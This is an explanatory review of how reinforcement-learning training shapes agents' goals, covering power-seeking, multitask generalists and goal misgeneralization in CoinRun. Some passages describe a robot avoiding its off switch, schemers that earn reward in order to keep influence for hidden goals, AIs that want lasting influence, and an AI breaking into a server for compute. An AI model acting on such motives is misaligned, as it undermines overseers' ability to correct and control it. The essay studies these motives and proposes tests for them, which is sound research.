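Training on many goals provides the information that Tarsney's theorem leaves out. If the robot must choose between these situations before it learns its errand, the better choice depends on how many of its errands have a single good outcome. It should make one outcome more likely if more than half do, and rule one out if fewer than half do. Two agents trained on the same number of goals could therefore learn to seek different kinds of power.

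Tarsney expects the convergence thesis to predict more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Tarsney expects it to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want.

### Testing whether an agent values options for themselves

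An experimenter can test whether the robot has come to value options for their own sake by telling it, before the fork, that the left room is best. A robot that keeps options open only as a means to its goal should go left. If it goes right, it may value the hall itself, but it may also be following a habit from training, where it always learned its goal late, or avoiding the effort of taking its goal into account.

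As with an outdated subgoal, more practice and higher stakes should rule out habit and saved effort as explanations for going right. Going right loses 0.05 on an average errand, but it loses 1 if the left room is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. A robot that still goes right in that case must either value the hall for its own sake by more than 1 or be bad at learning.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. A robot that expects more errands has a reason to stay on, because it gets no reward while it is off. The experimenter should train it on cases where no more errands will come and see whether it still avoids the off switch. Tests for power-seeking in language models need a similar control, because a model that keeps itself running may only be trying to finish its task.

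## Does an agent with many demands end up with one goal or several?

The robot at the fork had only one errand at a time. Suppose it now works days in a warehouse, where it earns reward for speed, and nights in a hospital, where it earns reward for not spilling medicines. Training could give it one goal that serves both jobs, such as getting a high score, or a separate goal for each building, speed in the warehouse and care in the hospital. Each period of training could also overwrite what the robot learned in the previous one, so that no set of goals lasts.

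### Telling the jobs apart

The outcome should depend on how much the jobs have in common and how easily the robot can tell which one it is doing. If both jobs reward the same disposition, such as taking the shortest route to a named target, work on either job strengthens it. If they reward opposite dispositions, the robot does best by switching between them, which it can do only if it can tell which building it is in.

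| | Robot can tell the jobs apart | Robot can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs reward the same disposition** | One goal | One goal |
| **Jobs reward opposite dispositions** | A goal for each job | No stable arrangement |

Nayebi's theorem about hidden regimes implies that a robot in the bottom-right cell can't do well at both jobs. Its behavior depends on how long each spell of training lasts. Suppose the robot carries its load carefully with some probability, and each spell in the hospital moves that probability 90% of the way to 1, while each spell in the warehouse moves it 90% of the way to 0. After many alternations, the probability swings between 9% and 91%, so the robot's priorities mostly reflect its latest job. If the spells are so short that each moves the probability only 10% of the way, it stays between 47% and 53%.

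Short spells may also favour a general method that suits both jobs, if one exists. Fast-changing tasks had this effect in Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues' number-predicting networks, but those networks had no goals, so the table remains a conjecture about agents that have them. One outcome in the table can also occur within another. A robot with a separate goal for each building might have a single goal that covers all its hospital errands.

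A robot with one goal, a high total score, can behave the same on every shift as a robot with two, since both would hurry in the warehouse and take care in the hospital. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving the robot a few spare minutes next to a charger at the end of a warehouse shift, when charging would help only with its later work in the hospital. A robot whose goal is a high total score should charge, while one whose only goal in the warehouse is speed has no reason to. The robot must not have practised charging at the end of its shifts, or habit could explain the result.

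### One scale for several needs

An agent's priorities can change from hour to hour while its goal stays the same. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for how this could work in animals, which must keep their blood sugar, temperature and other internal quantities near set levels. The formula combines every deviation from these levels into one number, the drive:

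D = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, h*ᵢ is its ideal level, and n and m are constants. The reward for an action is how much it lowers the drive.

Keramati and Gutkin assume that n > m > 1. Because n is greater than m, large shortfalls count disproportionately, so each unit of food is worth less than the one before. Because m is greater than 1, a severe need also reduces the reward for relieving other needs. If n and m were both 1, the drive would be the sum of the shortfalls, and a unit of food would be worth the same to a starving animal as to a slightly hungry one.

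Take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose an animal starts 4 units short of food and 2 units short of water. The table shows the reward for one more unit of food and for one more unit of water as the animal eats.

| Food shortfall | Water shortfall | Reward for eating | Reward for drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.64 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.19 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.71 |

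In the first row, the drive is √(4⁴ + 2⁴) = 16.49, and eating one unit lowers it to √(3⁴ + 2⁴) = 9.85. The reward for drinking rises almost sixfold over the four rows, although the water shortfall never changes. The animal's only goal throughout is to keep its drive low. But an observer who saw only the first row would conclude that it cares far more about food than water, and one who saw only the last row would conclude the opposite.

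Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward also minimizes its total deviation from the ideal, provided it discounts the future in both sums. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. An animal whose drive falls from 10 to 0 would earn 10 whether it ate at once or starved for 20 steps first. If it discounts by 5% per step, waiting cuts the reward to about 3.6.

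The formula fits several findings about real animals. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. But Keramati and Gutkin restricted the exponents to make the formula produce such patterns, so the fit isn't a strong test of it.

An animal also can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the benefit from taste and other sensations in the mouth. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. So even when all its needs share one scale, an animal may learn to seek the sensations that predict relief rather than relief itself.

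### A separate learner for each need

The drive formula merges the needs before the agent learns anything. An agent could instead have a separate learner for each need and settle conflicts between them only when it chooses a move. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent saw the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had an ideal value of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

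One design used a single network that earned reward for lowering the combined drive. The other used four networks, one per need. Each received the same information but earned reward only for its own need. The agent added up the four networks' estimates of each move's value and took the move with the highest total. The two designs had the same total number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor to suit the single network and used the same value for both designs.

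The single network did better with a longer initial period of random exploration, up to 10,000 steps. The four networks had almost no such period, making only 1% of their moves at random from the start, yet they did at least as well as the best single network. Halfway through the agents' lives, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single network then regulated the other three levels badly and didn't clearly recover, while the four networks were almost unaffected.

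Dulberg and colleagues think that the agent explores because its four networks value actions differently, so pursuing one need teaches the other networks about places they would have avoided. Suppose the food network values going left at 0.8 and right at 0.2, while the water network values left at 0.1 and right at 0.3. The totals are 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right, so the agent goes left and the water network learns about that part of the grid. After the agent has eaten, the food network values the two directions about equally, and the agent goes right.

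They expected the advantage to grow with the number of needs. In a later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), they reported that agents with a learner for each need kept their levels stable as the number of conflicting needs increased, and coped with changing environments. They attributed this to built-in exploration and more efficient representation of the needs.

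The 2022 experiment changed the reward as well as the number of learners, which complicates the comparison. With n = 4 and m = 2, a network with only one need has a drive equal to the square of its shortfall. An animal that is 4 units short of food and 2 short of water would then get 7 for eating one unit and 3 for drinking one, compared with 6.64 and 0.46 under the combined drive. In the four-network agent, hunger doesn't reduce the reward for drinking. Some of the agent's advantage could come from this simpler reward, and training a single network on the sum of the four separate rewards would show how much.

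Adding up separate estimates can also lead to bad choices. Each network estimates a move's value as if it alone would choose every later move. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with food, water and warmth each one step away in different directions, each worth 1, and it discounts future rewards by 10% per step. Moving to the food is worth 1 by the food network's estimate and 0.81 by each of the others, because the agent would have to return to the junction before going to water or warmth. The total is 2.62. Staying put is worth 0.9 by all three estimates, because each assumes that its own network will choose the next step. The total is 2.70, so the agent never moves. It sets off only when one need becomes more than 1.8 times as valuable as each of the others. Dulberg and colleagues did not give their agents the option to stand still, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of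 combining the estimates might do better than a sum.

An agent made of several parts can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. *Selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a competitive financial market, where a trade happens only if it leaves no trader worse off. No series of trades can lead such a market to a certain loss, yet in general no single utility function describes its behaviour. Suppose an agent has a food part and a water part, and each can veto any exchange. The agent will refuse to swap two meals and one drink for one meal and two drinks, or the reverse. It would still refuse if someone added a biscuit to the bundle on offer, so it isn't indifferent between the two. A capable agent's avoidance of obvious losses therefore doesn't show that it has one goal.

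### Sharing what the tasks have in common

Separate learners can be slow when their tasks overlap, because each has to learn the same things. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculate when an agent should accept slower learning. In their model, a task connects one feature of what the agent perceives, such as colour, to one type of response, such as speaking or pointing. An agent can use one representation of colour for every task that involves colour, or build a separate one for each task. Sharing makes learning faster, but the tasks then interfere with each other unless the agent does them one at a time.

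Each successful task earns 1. An agent that shares loses C on the second task in a batch because of the delay, 2C on the third, and so on. Sharing and separating are equally good when

C = 2 𝔼[α] (1 − F_separate / F_shared) / 𝔼[α(α − 1)]

Here α is the number of tasks that arrive together. Each F is the number of successes per task expected over the agent's life with that type of representation, with later successes weighted less if the agent discounts. If half the batches contain one task and half contain two, the right-hand side becomes 3(1 − F_separate/F_shared). An agent that would have 80% as many successes with separate representations as with shared ones should share if C is below 0.6.

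Sagiv and colleagues simulated lives of 1,000 trials in which 70% of batches contained a single task and the rest contained two, three or four. In one case, an agent with shared representations reached a 50% success rate after 200 trials, while one with separate representations took 400. With mild discounting, sharing was better unless C, the penalty for delay, exceeded about three quarters of the reward for a success (0.75). Their formula puts this threshold at about 0.4 without discounting, and at only 0.03 if life also lasts 10,000 trials. Sharing therefore suits short-lived or impatient agents, while long-lived agents can do better with separate representations. Larger batches also favour separation, because the delays add up.

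Sagiv and colleagues assume that sharing speeds up learning, based on earlier work with tasks that have features in common. Dulberg and colleagues found that separate networks learned faster, but their agents had four independent needs, each met by its own resource, so there was less to share.

Tasks can share a representation without sharing a goal. For example, a robot could use the same knowledge of corridors to hurry in one building and move carefully in another. But an agent that uses a shared representation for conflicting tasks must do them one at a time, so it needs some way to decide which task is active. This gives a limited agent a reason to have goals it can switch on and off, even if it uses the same knowledge to pursue all of them.

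### Motives that training strengthens

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen (2025) predicts an agent's motivations from the actions that training rewards. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal computations led to rewarded actions. Mallen calls such a computation a motivation for X if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to X. A motivation should therefore survive training if it produces actions that cause training to strengthen it.

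Take an AI that writes programs and earns reward for passing tests and for a high rating from a second model. Wanting to write correct programs will usually earn high reward, but not always, because some of the tests are wrong. Mallen identifies three kinds of motivation that could earn as much reward as possible:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something else closely tied to keeping its influence on the AI's behaviour.
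- A schemer has some other long-term goal and earns reward so that it will still have influence later, when it can pursue that goal.
- A patchwork, which Mallen calls a kludge, combines narrower motivations such as passing tests, pleasing the rating model and following fixed habits in certain contexts.

All three can behave identically in training. A patchwork has trouble with new kinds of task, because it doesn't yet contain a motivation that fits them. If the AI still knows which actions will earn reward, a general motivation such as reward-seeking will favour those actions, and training will strengthen it. Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes divided equally among different kinds of incentive, and a narrow motivation takes 100 episodes to develop. With four kinds of incentive, each narrow motivation gets 2,500 episodes, so a patchwork can cover all four. With 1,000 kinds, each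 gets only 10 and none develops, while a general motivation can gain strength in all 10,000.

This argument depends on the variety of incentives, and an AI can train on many tasks that share only a few. A hundred thousand programming problems scored by the same kind of test and the same rating model provide only two kinds of incentive. Mallen considers it highly plausible that real training has so little variety that one motivation for each type of reward function would be enough. An agent with broad abilities could then still have a set of narrow motives.

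Varied incentives don't by themselves favour reward-seeking over following instructions, which is also a general motive. An AI that follows instructions earns less reward than a reward-seeker only where the reward conflicts with the instruction, as when a faulty test rewards a program that doesn't do what the user asked. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by correcting the reward, or by changing the instruction during training to request the rewarded behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting.

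Training stops before an AI's behaviour is perfect, so the goals it develops don't depend only on what earns the most reward. Mallen notes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without finding some ways to cheat, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned earlier by imitating text. As with planning and stored responses, a single general goal may take less storage than many context-specific habits, but the habits take less time to run.

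The order of training can also matter. An AI that gets caught cheating early may never try it again, even if subtler cheating would get more reward later. Mallen accepts that the model won't predict much if such accidents dominate. Its definition of motivation also fits any behaviour, since one can always say that an AI is motivated to do what it does in each context. The three kinds of motivation differ in substance only where they predict different behaviour in new situations.

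### Which general motive?

Even if broad training produces a single motive, it may not be a desire for reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes several motives that would do equally well in typical training. An AI might want a high reward for the whole episode. It might want only the discounted future reward that follows its current action, which the simplest training methods use to decide how much to strengthen that action. Or it might want to keep influencing behaviour after training, even if that means giving up reward now.

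When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same effect on training. An AI that cares about the whole episode therefore behaves the same as one that cares only about its current action. The two can behave differently when actions earn separate rewards. If an action gains 2 now but loses 3 later in the same episode, an AI that cares about the whole episode won't take it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of one step, an AI that cares only about its current action won't take it either, because the loss still counts as 2.7. If the delay is ten steps, the loss counts as only 1.05, so that AI takes the action.

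To detect an AI that wants lasting influence, developers could honestly offer it full control of its reward inside a sealed environment. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should accept, even if it knows developers may then refuse to deploy it, while one that wants lasting influence should decline. An AI that wants reward might also decline if it suspects a trick, so the test works only if the AI believes the offer.

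If developers remove every AI that accepts, the ones left may want influence or be schemers, which also have a reason to decline. Redwood Research sees signs of reward-seeking in some current models, but these alone don't show that a model has one motive across all contexts.

### Can goals stay separate in a capable agent?

A very capable agent might be unable to keep its goals separate, regardless of what its training rewards. Two researchers debate this in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a published dialogue. One of them, Matt, distinguishes a system that pursues the same goal in every context from one that can pursue goals but whose goal, if any, depends on the context. Matt thinks high capability requires only the second kind.

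Their main example is an AI that can complete a six-month research project and runs short of computing power. It could get more by breaking into a server. Matt argues that the AI might know how to do this without ever considering it, because how much an agent knows is separate from how many situations it plans toward goals in. For example, an AI might choose chess moves by searching ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

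Matt's opponent replies that research constantly requires an agent to notice what it lacks and find a way to get it. An AI that has practised this in thousands of situations should also do it when it lacks computing power. The opponent adds that any truly new project would contain at least ten steps less like the AI's training than the break-in is, so an agent that can handle those steps has little reason to stop at the break-in.

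Matt answers that what an AI retrieves can depend on arbitrary features of its context. Some language models can say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Matt also imagines an AI trained to imitate a particular scientist's style of research, which might stop thinking of certain strategies without acquiring a goal of working in that style. The opponent thinks the AI could overcome such a limit. After six months, it might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of idea and deliberately practise having them. If working in that style were one of its goals, it would be much more likely to keep the style.

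The opponent begins by claiming that context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection, meaning that an agent that examined them would change them. The dialogue ends before the two discuss this properly. A commenter suggests that an agent could be useful while never questioning its highest-level aims, as some people do a job for decades without asking what it is for. The opponent doubts this because solving hard problems involves failing and reconsidering the overall strategy. The commenter replies that an agent could reconsider its strategy without reconsidering its goal.

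Reflection gives an agent a reason to change its separate goals only if they interfere with each other. If nothing the robot does in the warehouse affects the hospital, its warehouse goal gives it no reason to change its hospital goal. Suppose instead that the two shifts share 10 units of battery charge a day and the buildings alternate daily in going first. A shift's results equal the square root of the charge it uses. If each shift uses all the charge it can get, each building gets √10, or 3.16, every other day and nothing on the days between, an average of 1.58 a day. If the shifts split the charge equally, each building gets √5, or 2.24, every day.

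Both goals therefore give the robot a reason to adopt a common rule for the battery, if it remembers one shift during the next and can commit to the rule. The robot would then seem to have a single goal in decisions about the battery. But the rule leaves both original goals in place, and the robot could still hurry in the warehouse and take care in the hospital. This kind of reflection produces a compromise between the goals, which need not cover matters where they don't conflict.

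## How do generalist reinforcement-learning agents differ from specialists in behaviour and priorities?

A single network trained on many tasks has to divide limited capacity and practice among them. The division depends partly on how many points each task awards, which is arbitrary.

### Large rewards and frequent rewards

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on 57 Atari video games. After each stretch of play, the learning rule makes the agent's actions more or less likely by an amount proportional to

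return − expected return

where the return is the discounted reward that followed. A game that awards thousands of points therefore changes the network far more than a game that awards ten.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at each of two tasks, and success is worth 100 in task A and 1 in task B. A success produces an update of 100 − 50 = 50 in A and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in B. If the tasks push the same part of the network in opposite directions, A's updates outweigh B's unless B comes up more than a hundred times as often.

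This is not a fault if the designer only wants points. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the generalist's objective as the total reward in an episode, averaged over environments and tasks. By that standard, raising success at A from 50% to 51% is worth as much as raising success at B from 0 to 100%. But points in different Atari games are not comparable, and Hessel and colleagues judged their agent by its median score relative to a human player's, so training on raw points served their objective badly.

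An older remedy for differences in reward size between tasks was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. This limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive, so a task that gives a reward of 1 a hundred times per episode still outweighs a task that gives it once. Clipping can also change which strategy is best within a game. If the agent has time to collect either ten 1-point pellets or one 100-point fruit, the fruit is the better choice, but clipping reduces its value to 1 point and makes the ten pellets worth more.

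PopArt instead keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game, and trains on (return − μ)/σ. In the example, μ and σ are both 50 for A and both 0.5 for B, so a success counts as 1 in either task. PopArt applies the same μ and σ to every return within a game, so the ranking of strategies in that game stays the same.

As the agent improves, its returns change, and so do μ and σ. If σ for A doubled to 100, the network's existing outputs would convert to different numbers of points. PopArt therefore adjusts the network's last layer at the same time to keep its predictions unchanged. Here it would halve an output of 1 to 0.5, so the prediction would stay at 100 points (50 × 1 + 50 before, 100 × 0.5 + 50 after).

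The table gives median scores across the 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Rewards in training | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

Without either remedy, the agent learned nothing in at least half the games. DeepMind (2018) attributed this to the variation in reward scale. Hessel and colleagues also tried giving each game its own value prediction without rescaling. That agent did slightly worse than the ordinary one, so the extra capacity doesn't explain PopArt's success.

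These scores show which skills the training favoured, but not which reward the agent would choose if one scene offered both.

Newer generalists handle the imbalance in other ways. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained an agent called Newt on 200 tasks, from walking to arcade games. Newt predicts values on a logarithmic scale. With the formula ln(1 + x), for instance, returns of 100 and 1 become 4.6 and 0.7. The designers also set a separate discount factor for each task, because episodes differ greatly in length, so training rewards more patience in some tasks than in others.

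### Experimenting in unfamiliar games

Stooke and colleagues trained their agents in XLand, a simulated world. Every goal there gives a reward of 1 for each step on which it is satisfied and 0 otherwise, but some goals are easier to keep satisfied than others. The researchers then observed a trained agent in situations it had never encountered.

In one task, the agent had to put a yellow cube and a black cube near a purple one while keeping the yellow and black cubes apart. It pushed all three together, looked at them, and kept rearranging them for most of a minute. When it happened to line them up with the purple cube in the middle, it looked again and stopped. The agent never observes its reward, so it had to recognize success from the image. The researchers could use the network's internal activity to predict with at least 80% accuracy whether the agent was in a rewarding state.

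Another goal could be met in any of three ways. The agent started carrying a black pyramid toward an orange floor, then saw a yellow sphere. Its internal estimate for the option "pyramid near yellow sphere" rose sharply, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

Stooke and colleagues identified these behaviours from individual episodes by matching what the agent did to its internal value estimates. They acknowledge that some of the behaviours have a more mundane possible explanation. When an agent threw objects around until one landed in a position that formed a ramp, it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or it may just have had a general habit of moving things around when stuck.

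In a larger test, researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. Across 500 simple tasks, the agent scored almost as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory they wiped when the goal changed. If the old goal had still strongly influenced the agent, its score should have been lower. This is evidence that the agent pursues whatever goal it is currently given, at least when the other players do nothing. An average score could still hide small detours toward the old goal.

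The agents also acquired a tendency that the immediate task didn't necessarily reward. In one game, two players each needed a sphere, and two spheres lay equally far away. As training went on, copies of the agent increasingly took the sphere that the other player wasn't after. They may have learned this in other games in which conflict reduced their reward. Moving the uncontested sphere farther away would show how much reward the agent would give up to avoid a conflict.

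Training on 700,000 different games did not teach the agent to avoid dead ends. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and stayed there. The training worlds had contained no inescapable places, so the agent had never had a reason to avoid moves it couldn't undo.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand with hidden rules, such as two objects vanishing when they touch. Its agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier ones. In a task where one wrong pairing destroys the objects, AdA spent its first attempts trying combinations. After finding the solution, it collected the right objects more and more directly. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks. The team measured that improvement statistically, but used trajectories and videos to identify the pattern of exploring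 and then refining.

Showing AdA all the rules in advance would test whether it experiments only as a means to its goal.

Neither project compared its generalist with an equally skilled specialist. Stooke and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on single test tasks for 100 million steps. Most of these agents earned no reward, and the generalist had already practised for billions of steps. The Adaptive Agents Team compared AdA with people, with differently trained versions of AdA, and with AdA after further training on the test tasks. A skilled specialist in the cube puzzle might also rearrange the cubes and inspect the result.

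### How close do recent generalists come to specialists?

A general learning method doesn't necessarily produce a generalist agent. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that *DreamerV3* uses one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but learns a separate model and policy for each.

SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained a small version of Google's Gemini model to follow instructions in many 3D games, using a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced players, though it was weaker at combat. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. The team compared it with people, its predecessor and unmodified Gemini, but not with agents trained on a single game, so we can't tell whether training on many games made it worse at any one of them.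 Training on the games did lower the model's scores elsewhere, by about 8% in programming, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science.

In some of SIMA 2's tests, an agent also fails if it keeps acting after it has finished. This tests behaviour, but it bears somewhat on goals, since an agent that wanted wood for its own sake might keep chopping. But the team included examples of standing still in the training data, so the agent's stopping can't be attributed to the variety of games.

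Studies of robots offer more direct comparisons. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one controller for 12 humanoid robots earned about 85% as much reward as specialist controllers, each trained for a single robot. After extra training on a particular robot, it earned about 10% more than that robot's specialist. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), a shared policy for getting up after a fall succeeded more than 58% of the time on every robot, including one whose specialist never learned to get up. The robots in each study had different bodies but the same objective, so the results are more about variety in environments than variety in goals.

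A generalist's performance also depends on how it is trained. In *SEAgent* (2025), a model that learned to operate several computer programs at once did worse than specialists in each. The researchers then trained one model to imitate the specialists' successes and had it practise further on all the programs. This generalist outperformed the specialists combined.

The training method can also affect how much worse a generalist performs than specialists. According to figures in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), replacing specialists with a generalist lowered success rates on real robots by about 11 percentage points under ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 3.3 points under a method that reweights the training examples.

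### Where tasks help and where they interfere

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that training one agent on many tasks is hard because the mix of experience keeps shifting, the same internal features must serve conflicting objectives, and an update that helps one task can undo progress on another. They trained an agent to predict the results of its actions but not to plan with those predictions. It matched or outperformed Newt, an agent that does plan, on all ten groups of tasks. An agent without the prediction training also matched or outperformed Newt on the four groups where they tested it.

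This result counts against a simple version of the argument that variety favours search at run time, because a generalist can do well on many control tasks by responding directly to its situation and instruction. The argument may still hold for tasks with longer detours, where a direct response is harder to learn.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Mixture-of-World Models* that standard single world models predict poorly when tasks look and behave differently, and they propose a model with separate modules.

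Skills often carry over between similar tasks. In the text adventures of *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on a large map with few objects improved performance on a large map with many objects by 48%, as much as training on the second map did. In *MARSHAL* (2025), a language model trained only on tic-tac-toe, a competitive game, also improved at a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players share a score. Wanting to beat the other player would not have helped in Hanabi, so the model more likely transferred a skill, such as planning over turns.

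Other combinations hurt performance. In *Gym-V* (2026), training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, could lower performance on the number puzzle 2048. Training on visual geometry helped least with other kinds of problem and lowered performance on some.

Narrow training after broad training can also erase skills. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) started with a robot policy trained on 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on one more. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the worse the policy did on its earlier tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning on a growing number of tasks prevented this forgetting and improved performance on unseen tasks, whereas training the policy to imitate its own filtered attempts did not.

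### From scores to goals

All these transfer and forgetting results are scores. The larger comparisons mostly measured scores too:

| Study | Compared the generalist with | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues | Generalists without rescaling, and 57 specialists that used an older algorithm | Scores |
| Stooke and colleagues | Earlier versions, and beginners on single tasks | Scores, behaviour and response to a new goal |
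| Adaptive Agents Team | People and other versions of AdA | Scores and behaviour |
| SIMA Team | People, SIMA 1 and Gemini | Scores, some of which required stopping |
| Hansen and colleagues; Obando-Ceron and colleagues | Other generalists | Scores |
| The two humanoid studies | A specialist for each robot | Scores |
| *SEAgent* | A specialist for each program | Scores |

An experimenter can learn about an agent's goals only from situations where the candidate goals would lead it to act differently. Suppose an agent wants either coins or gems, and a coin and a gem lie at opposite ends of a corridor. If the agent heads for its goal on 90% of trials, a trip to the coin is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if it wants coins as if it wants gems. Two such trips favour coins by 81 to 1. If the coin and gem lie in the same direction, the agent's first move can't distinguish the two goals, however many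 trials are run. Tests that pit an intended goal against a proxy are designed to separate the two, which ordinary benchmarks do only by accident.

Each trial provides less evidence about an agent's goal when the agent is less skilled. If the agent heads for its goal on only 60% of trials, each trip to the coin multiplies the odds that the coin is its goal by 1.5, and it takes eleven trips in a row for the odds to exceed 81 to 1.

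The agent's skill at reaching each target also matters. Suppose a generalist is trained on raw points, with blue doors worth 100 in one task and red doors worth 1 in another. In a room with both, it might choose blue only because it never learned to reach red doors reliably. The experimenter should first train it until it reaches each color equally often when only that door is present, then offer both doors and move the blue one farther away until the agent chooses each half the time.

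The extra distance measures how strongly the agent favours blue. If this distance is greater than it is for an equally skilled agent trained with PopArt, the scale of rewards has changed the agent's priorities as well as its abilities. The room should not resemble either training task more than the other. Hessel and colleagues' agent has to work out from the screen which game it is playing, so its choice of door could reflect a mistaken belief about the task. The choice could also come from a default policy that the agent uses in every room.

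Hansen and colleagues have released a trained specialist for each of Newt's 200 tasks, so researchers could compare specialists with a generalist without training every agent themselves. They would still have to compare agents of similar skill and allow for differences in what each has learned to detect.

Changing the goal partway through an episode would be an unfair test of an ordinary specialist. Having only ever had one goal, it has had no reason to learn what a new instruction means, and that alone would make it continue toward the old target. The experimenter could give it just enough practice with instructions to switch targets as reliably as the generalist in an easy maze. If it still went farther out of its way than the generalist to reach the old target in a new maze, narrow training would be a more likely source of a standing goal than general training.

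## Does more varied training make an agent learn the intended goal?

Training the coin robot in more mazes may teach it the intended goal of seeking coins instead of corners, depending on how the mazes differ. If the coin is in the north-east corner of every maze, training in a thousand mazes rewards corner-seeking just as much as training in one.

### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for measuring how well trained agents cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the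 level, but they generally ignored the coin. They had learned general skills from the varied levels, but the coin had always been at the end, so training never rewarded them for preferring the coin to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up when it happens to be on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of new levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. Without this comparison, 59% might have looked like partial success. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid obstacles. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

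"Reach the end of the level" is also an inexact description of the agent's goal. The network has two parts, one that chooses moves and one that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the predictions were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, although its predictions were highest just before the wall. Its moves therefore suggest a goal of going right, even though its predictions point to a goal of reaching the wall.

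In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys were useful in training only for opening chests, but an agent that pursued them as an end in themselves would have done just as well there.

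### Levels that separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels. With only 2% of levels changed, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and changing more levels helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little. If it missed 41% of the randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it would have missed a coin in only about 0.8% (0.02 × 0.41) of its training levels.

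Training doesn't have to put the coin everywhere it might later appear. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level also went for coins anywhere else in it. In mazes, where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent can go to the corner first and look for the cheese once it is close. With a small region, an agent that only goes to the exact corner can miss the cheese, but one that uses this mixed strategy does almost as well as one that heads for the cheese from the start.

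What matters is therefore the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point:

| Training levels | Levels that separate coin from end | Most that ignoring the coin can lose per level, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

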